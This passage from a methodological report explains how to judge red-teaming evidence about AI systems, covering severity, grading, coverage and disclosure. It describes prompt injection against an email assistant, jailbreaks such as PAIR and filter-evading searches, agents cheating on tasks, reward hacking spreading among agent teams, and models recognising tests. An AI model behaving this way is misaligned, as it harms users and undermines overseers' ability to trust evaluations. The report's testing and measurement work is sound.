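| The failure is reproducible | Repeated runs of the same input, with a count of how many failed |
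| The output is harmful and correct | An expert's check, or a test with known answers |
| The output gives someone an ability they lacked | A comparison between people who use the model and similar people who use a search engine or other ordinary tools |
| A realistic attacker can reach the weakness | A successful attack with only the access, skill and number of attempts such an attacker would have |
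| The system's permissions turn the failure into damage | A test of the complete system, or an inspection of what its tools and credentials allow |
| The weakness is hard to repair | An attempted repair, then new attacks and a check that ordinary requests still work |

A failure can meet some of these criteria and still not matter much. For example, a model might misspell a name every time, despite all attempts to correct it.

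People can easily mistake evidence that an AI system can be misused for evidence that it gives attackers a new ability. Microsoft's red team starts its planning from the harm a product could do. In one case described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team jailbroke a language model into playing a scammer, then connected it to speech software so that it could talk to its victims. This showed that someone could build an automated scam caller, but showing that it gives scammers a new ability would require comparing it with the calls they already make.

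Assessing permissions should also include considering what a system's output can lead a user to do. In another of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples, a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant include a malicious link in its summary. This can cause harm even if the assistant isn't allowed to send anything, because a user who trusts the summary may click the link, which could install malware or steal data.

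### Grading harmful answers

Early jailbreak studies often counted any reply other than a refusal as a success. One reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and included what looked like the start of instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. The full text contained nothing usable about explosives.

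Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a judge model to grade each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the reply's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and a program rescales both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. On 1,361 replies that people had also graded, StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.012 higher than the human scores, while those from a search for refusal phrases were 0.484 higher.

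A convincing reply can still be wrong, and a high score doesn't show that the reply gave anyone a new ability. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would do no harm. A model could get full marks without providing anything that was hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues reprint a version of the grading instructions that has the judge choose the higher rating when in doubt. This suits a developer who wants to miss as little as possible, but it raises estimates of harm.

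### Jailbreaks that make answers worse

Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered the requests anyway, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

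Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse ordinary biology or maths questions, through instructions or extra training, and then jailbroke them. The tax is

(B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, cost it 91% of that accuracy, leaving it with about 8% right. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers cost very little accuracy, but that method worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Overall, a jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax.

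PAIR was one of the most effective jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' test, which graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Rewording may barely affect a request for general advice but ruin one for a calculation. A tester who wants to know whether answers are correct has to check that directly.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

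Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared three sizes of Llama. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, since 19 of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some messages that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that makes a safety filter misjudge a request. The question stays the same, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. The attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on a jailbroken model being less capable.

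The jailbreak tax remains for some tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set of questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40% on average. The main figures may also slightly understate the loss, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the one that gave the most correct answers. An attacker who doesn't know the answers can't choose that way. Passing a biology test shows that a model has retained its knowledge, but not whether a particular person could use that knowledge to build a weapon.

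### How vulnerability scores work

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Version 3.1 has a simple formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one system. The first part measures damage:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions can be trusted) and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. The second part measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

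exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U.

V is 0.85 if an attacker can work over the internet and falls to 0.2 if they need physical access. K is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and lower otherwise. U is 0.85 if the attack needs no help from a user and 0.62 if it does. The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is 0, the score is also 0. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and those from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

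Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced this formula with a lookup table that experts helped rank. In both versions, the base score describes how bad a flaw could be and leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it. Optional ratings let an organisation adjust the score for known attacks and its own safeguards.

OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, has been developing AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents. Its 2025 draft rated an agent out of ten for features such as autonomy, memory and tool use, then averaged that rating with the CVSS score. These features matter because an agent that acts alone can do more damage before anyone notices. But averaging can hide a serious flaw. If a flaw scores 9 on CVSS and the agent scores 3 for its features, the average is 6, even though the agent's simplicity does not reduce the damage already counted in the 9.

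### Two findings about the email assistant

Suppose a version of the email assistant can read the whole mailbox and reply without the user's approval. A prompt search finds 300 emails that make the assistant write an insulting summary of the sender. An analyst working from the design plants a message that can make it send private mail to a stranger.

| | Offensive summary | Planted message |
|---|---|---|
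| Reproducible | 90 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs |
| Harmful and correct | Insulting, but only the user sees it | Contains genuine private mail |
| New ability | None | A stranger can read mail that was closed to them |
| Realistic attacker | Anyone who can email the user, though they gain little | Anyone who can email the user |
| Permissions | Nothing happens after the summary | The assistant can read everything and send without approval |
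| Repair | Probably new instructions or a check on the wording | Limits on reading and sending are easy to add, but training may never remove the cause |
| CVSS score | 0 | 7.1 or 5.9 |

The offensive summary is far easier to reproduce, and the search found 300 examples of it. But the planted message is much more severe, because an attacker who sent it to 10,000 users would get private mail from about 200 of them.

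The planted message has two possible CVSS scores because the formula has no input for its 2% success rate, and the tester has to decide whether such a low rate makes the attack complex. The attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, so the impact is 4.22. The attacker works over the internet without an account, and the user has to ask for a summary. If the tester classes the attack as simple, exploitability is 2.84 and the total is 7.1, which is rated high. If the tester classes it as complex, exploitability is 1.62 and the total is 5.9, which is rated medium.

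The offensive summary scores 0 under CVSS because it leaks nothing, alters no data and leaves the service running. Accurate instructions for making a poison would score 0 for the same reason. A developer therefore needs a separate scale, such as a graded harm score, for failures where the text itself is harmful.

The ranking also depends on the product. If the company began sending summaries automatically to the people mentioned in them, the insults would reach their targets. If the assistant could read only the message it was answering, an attacker could steal little with the planted message.

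### From a shared design to a severe weakness

People sometimes argue that a weakness must be severe because it is architectural, meaning that it comes from the basic design. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. All systems of a certain kind rely on the same assumption.
2. The assumption is false.
3. An attacker can exploit this.
4. Nothing else limits the damage.

If all four premises are true, the weakness is severe in every such system. For email assistants, the assumption might be that the model never treats message text as a command. An analyst can support the first premise by reading about how the products work. The second is also fairly well supported, because models receive instructions and data in one sequence and have repeatedly mistaken one for the other.

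We can't tell from those facts how often an attack works. A model that follows 30% of planted instructions and one that follows 0.1% both have the shared sequence. To support the third premise, someone has to attack the system under realistic conditions.

An analyst has to check the fourth premise for each product. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components with the right controls, and that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Some controls help less than they seem to. Suppose the assistant may reply only to people already in the conversation. A stranger who sent the planted message is in the conversation, so the assistant could still paste private mail into its reply. Limiting what the assistant can read while it answers a stranger would work better. An analyst can discover this from one product's plan, but the conclusion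 won't carry over to a product with different permissions.

Design analysis of a whole class of systems therefore often supports only the first two premises. The Copilot flaw in *EchoLeak* was a stronger case because Aim Labs found an actual route from a stranger's email to private data in that specific product.

A shared weakness is especially bad because an attacker can reuse a technique against many products. It may also be impossible to remove. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses in AI to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and to the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet. Neither has a general fix, so engineers block known attacks where they can, make new ones harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. The severity of a weakness in a given system can therefore keep changing even if the weakness is permanent.

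For this reason, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the class of weakness separately from each specific attack, as security teams already do. MITRE, for example, lists classes of weakness in its CWE catalogue and individual flaws in particular products in CVE. It makes sense to score the severity of the individual flaw, because the product's permissions and safeguards are known.

### From many prompts to a severe problem

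The number of harmful prompts a search finds doesn't establish how severe a failure is, because a search that runs twice as long may find twice as many in the same system.

The 300 insulting summaries might all come from emails that quote an argument, with the assistant copying the angry tone. The developer could tell the assistant to summarise arguments in neutral language, then rerun the 300 emails and new ones that quote arguments. If nearly all the insults disappear from the summaries of both sets, the failures probably had a common cause. If they disappear only for the original 300, the change has stopped the insults in those cases without fixing what causes them.

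Failures that look unrelated may also share a cause. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types* (2026) reports that models use the same internal mechanism to produce different types of harmful response. If so, successful prompts in ten categories of harm are not evidence of ten separate weaknesses. But the prompts could have got past the model's refusals in different ways, and each way would then need its own fix.

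The number of prompts that work is useful evidence for claims other than severity. For example, if hundreds of differently worded emails work, an attacker needs little skill to find one. But a planted message needs only one wording that works, and the damage depends on what happens after it succeeds.

### Few flaws exploited, and one very large theft

Most recorded software flaws never lead to a known attack. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, and the security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). This low rate is a good reason to ask for evidence about attackers before calling a flaw severe. But a flaw that is easy to reach in popular software is much more attractive to attackers than average, so the rate doesn't give the probability for any particular flaw.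 It also doesn't measure losses, and a single attack can be enormously expensive.

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft, urges crypto industry to block transactions*, and North Korea denied it. Some coverage focused on AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes how the attack began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement. The engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, so the attack began without any AI model failing.

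Binance replaced that computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the later steps from the company's incident report. In September, the attackers offered a second engineer a fake job interview and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets.

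The AI tool helped the attackers move between computers inside the company. It is unclear whether they manipulated it with a planted instruction or used it with the engineer's own access, so the theft is not a confirmed prompt injection. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the tool was the new element. The other steps, including exploiting an overly broad permission for deploying software, did not require a model.

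The severity of the AI tool's weakness in the Binance theft depends on what the tool was allowed to do and whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it. The $6.3 billion loss doesn't measure that severity, because narrower credentials or a stricter approval service might have stopped the theft even after the tool had failed. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance's repairs included rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials.

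The theft also illustrates Weissman's "beading" of minor flaws into a serious one. Testers who rated an infected laptop, an internal assistant and an overly broad permission separately might have given each a moderate score. To rate a tool like Binance's, testers would have to trace its connections to find which computers and credentials an attacker could reach next.

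## Judging how much a test has covered

Developers often support the claim that a test was thorough by giving the number of prompts they used. Coverage, however, is a fraction:

coverage = items examined / items in the set.

A claim about coverage means little unless the tester specifies the set that coverage is measured against. That set could be all possible inputs, or a list of harms, kinds of attack, components or design assumptions.

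### One test, five denominators

Suppose a team sends the email assistant 3,000 test emails, spread evenly over ten kinds of harm. Each email makes a plain request in English in the body of the message, and the assistant never does anything harmful.

| Set | Items in the set | Items examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | at most 3,000 | practically 0% |
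| Kinds of harm on the team's list | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Kinds of attack, such as role play or encoding | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Places where a stranger's text can enter | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Design assumptions from the earlier analysis | 6 | 1 | 17% |

The team could truthfully report that it covered every category of harm, even though it did not open an attachment, look at the approval screen or press the stop button.

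Testers can only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to group inputs that they expect the system to handle similarly. A test can include every item on several lists and still miss most of the combinations. With ten harms, ten kinds of attack and ten languages, ten prompts can include every item on all three lists, but they cover only ten of the 1,000 combinations. Anthropic's security incidents likewise involved a combination of conditions that none of its pre-release tests had included.

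A very large test can also be narrow. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long public contest against 22 models. Contestants tried to produce 44 specific behaviours, so each received about 41,000 attempts on average. The contest produced a lot of evidence about those behaviours but very little about any others.

The list may be incomplete. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one because it left out a set of tests in which models also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

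### Limits that testers set in advance

CSET compares red-teaming to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars might give its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a persuasive caller might give them personnel files. If testers with lockpicks fail to open the vault, the bank has learned little about whether a caller could talk an employee into opening it.

Software tools impose similar limits. CSET reviewed 23 of them, including 18 that could run tests directly, and argues that each has a built-in threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a fixed set of prompts and focuses on prompt injection. A tool with a fixed set may be unable to test long conversations or attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is more flexible, but testers have to supply their own data and code. A team without programmers may therefore be limited to the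 threat model that a tool's developers chose.

The tool also limits which failures the team will notice. More than half of the tools used an AI model to score replies, and none provided explicit support for human scoring. CSET found no discussion of the scores' reliability in the tools' documentation.

Time limits have a similar effect on human testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce. Some returned to the same one repeatedly, and harder areas may have gone untested. Broad instructions were meant to encourage variety but did not always do so. Experts with more time explored different risks in more detail, although the choice of experts introduces its own bias.

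The same paper surveys 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. A developer who took test ideas from this literature would find many more for offensive text than for leaks.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

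Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational distribution and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)^n. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any θ that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) ≈ −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is approximately −θ, so

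θ ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction TPR (the true positive rate), the bound rises to 3/(n × TPR). If a judge that detects 76% of failures finds none in 3,000 prompts, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.13%.

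**Clustered tests** make the bound too low. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 25 scenarios run 120 times each. If the system always fails in some scenarios and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information. The tester has in effect run 25 tests, so the bound should be 3/25, or 12%.

Real cases usually fall somewhere between 25 and 3,000. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, and each scenario has m runs, a rough estimate of the number of independent tests is

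n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 120 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 233 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.3%. This calculation assumes that the 25 scenarios are a random sample of what users do. If someone wrote them by hand, it applies only to situations like those the writer had in mind.

An attacker does not choose inputs at random, so the bound does not apply, as the re-test of 12 defences showed. If one email in a million makes the assistant send out private mail, a test of 3,000 random emails has a 99.7% chance of missing all such emails, but an attacker needs to find only one.

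Testers can partly get around this by sampling attackers instead of prompts. If 30 attackers each try to break the system and all fail, the same calculation suggests that fewer than about 10% of attackers would succeed. This estimate applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and time, and only if the 30 worked independently.

### Using repeats to estimate what is missing

When a search finds failures, how often they repeat gives some indication of how much it has missed. The search has probably found most of what it is likely to find if nearly every new failure resembles an earlier one, but there are probably other kinds it has not reached if many have appeared only once.

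The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number. Let pᵢ be the chance that a success is of kind i. After N independent successes, the expected chance that the next one is of a new kind is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N,

because each kind contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that it has not yet appeared. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is

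Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

Dividing the second sum by N gives almost the same expression as the first sum. A tester can therefore estimate the chance of seeing a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by N.

Suppose a search has found 200 emails that fool the assistant. They fall into 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next successful email is of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. Because the count of 12 is small, the real chance could easily be 3% or 9%.

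This number depends on how the tester sorts the successes. Someone who treats every difference in wording as a new kind will get a much higher estimate than someone who groups emails by the weakness they exploit. The estimate also doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how severe they are. The remaining 6% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones.

The estimate also applies only to the search that produced the successes. A search that learns to repeat what works, as Tava's attackers did, can produce hundreds of successes of the same few kinds. The estimate would then be close to zero, even if a different search would immediately find something new. A search limited to email bodies could likewise stop finding new kinds without ever trying a calendar invitation.

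### Forecasting from near misses

These methods count a refusal as a pass, even if the model would comply with the same prompt on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's small chance of failure to predict what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than a developer can test.

For each query, they estimate p, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The queries with the highest values of p matter most, so they convert p to a score that spreads out small probabilities:

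ψ = −log(−log p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Among n queries, the top score is typically near the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test, then extend the line to a larger n.

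Suppose, for example, that the top one in 100 queries has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and the top one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and on the fitted line it halves again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the top one in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top one in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but could predict that a group of 100,000 would include a query that fails 10% of the time.

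To test the method, the researchers had a model write queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful reply to any one query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the target model, which takes much less computation than collecting many replies.

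The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates are more worrying because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

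A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The researchers collected complete replies and checked whether they contained a keyword associated with correct instructions. They correctly forecast whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of success 75% of the time. However, a keyword does not prove that the instructions would work, and the models in these experiments are now old.

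A model can also be risky even if no single query often causes failures. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, and that people do not adapt their queries to the model. A forecast for the email assistant based on last month's mail would not cover a new calendar feature or an attacker who studies the filter. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the tested range, which Jones and colleagues checked only for increases of up to about a thousandfold. Each fit uses just ten scores, so an unusual set of test queries can skew it.

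Prompt search has different weaknesses. For example, Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss failures if it changes the wrong part of the input. A developer who uses both methods relies less on the assumptions of either.

### A cheating rate from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

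Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Replacing a single scenario could therefore change the order of the best models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, the scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The repeats show how consistently a model behaves in a scenario, but they add no new situations.

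Larger differences are more convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%. The results are strong evidence that Gemini cheats more than Opus 5.5 on tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's scenarios but were far apart on a different set of tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. These findings are tentative because peralice had only a couple of days for the work.

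The author also added a sentence to one environment saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate there fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognises some tests without being told, its measured rates may be lower than its rates in use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers. A model might still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test, and outsiders cannot check which situations the private items cover.

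A low cheating rate among agents tested alone also doesn't show that they will rarely cheat in teams, where cheating can spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

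People may also want to draw conclusions about more dangerous work. Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes in its headline the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still behave badly in a high-stakes situation that none of the 25 scenarios resembles.

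### Would the method have noticed a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) is unlikely. Part of the argument is that severe misalignment affecting a model across most situations would probably have been noticed. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that its list of ways things could go wrong is complete enough.

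METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

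This doubt matters even if every test came back clean. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the risk is high, and a method reports low risk 99% of the time when the risk really is low. If the method would also report low risk 90% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result reduces the 10% only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%.

If the method would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the probability that the risk is high to about 1.1%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a reassuring result is more informative when the method is more likely to detect a high risk if there is one.

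Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its methods might miss something for several reasons. Models might recognise tests more often, or hide abilities better, than the company believes. They might also have forms of misalignment that appear only in particular contexts and are harder to find than expected. Running more of the same tests would do little to address these problems.

Testers can check a method more directly by seeing whether it finds failures that are already known. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known security incidents and no others as severe. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have found all four about 6% of the time. This is reassuring for incidents of the same kind, though the people who designed the search already knew about those four. Developers can make the check harder by having another team plant failures without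 telling the testers what they are.

The review also had limited coverage. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess the argument but did not test the models. METR's doubts are therefore a reason to put less weight on the absence of bad results, not evidence that the models are dangerous. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

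### What testers need to disclose

In three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the organisers published no specific examples of harmful behaviour. There was no standard for what to report, and none of the organisers gave the full cost. The researchers propose a list of questions covering the system, threat model, team, resources and results, and recommend that reports name any important risks that testers knowingly left out. Together with the calculations above, these recommendations suggest the following minimum.

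| What to disclose | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The version of the system, including its safeguards and permissions | Whether the results apply to the system in use |
| The threat model, and the testers' access, tools, expertise and time | Which failures the testers had a realistic chance of finding |
| The lists of harms, attacks, components and assumptions, with untested items marked | What each claim of coverage uses as its denominator |
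| How testers chose the inputs, and whether they adapted them to the defences | Whether the results concern ordinary use, known attacks or a determined attacker |
| The number of scenarios and runs, with results for each scenario | How many independent tests there were, and whether a few scenarios determine the result |
| The number of failures of each kind, and the rule for sorting them | How likely the same search is to find something new |
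| The judge's error rates, and any test with planted failures | How many failures the testers may have missed |
| Any evidence withheld, and whether the conclusions depend on it | How far an outsider can check the conclusions |

Some testers already disclose parts of this. NIST warns that its figures for cheating on benchmarks include only the cases its review tool detected, and that the tool may have missed some. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

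Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as working attacks or information that would help competitors. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to examine the evidence as well as the developers' conclusions.

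Much of the information in the table is of no use to an attacker. The team that tested the email assistant could report that it sent 3,000 English emails with requests in the body, covering ten kinds of harm and one kind of attack. It could add that it did not test attachments, calendar invitations, the approval screen or the stop button, and that nobody adapted the emails to the filter.
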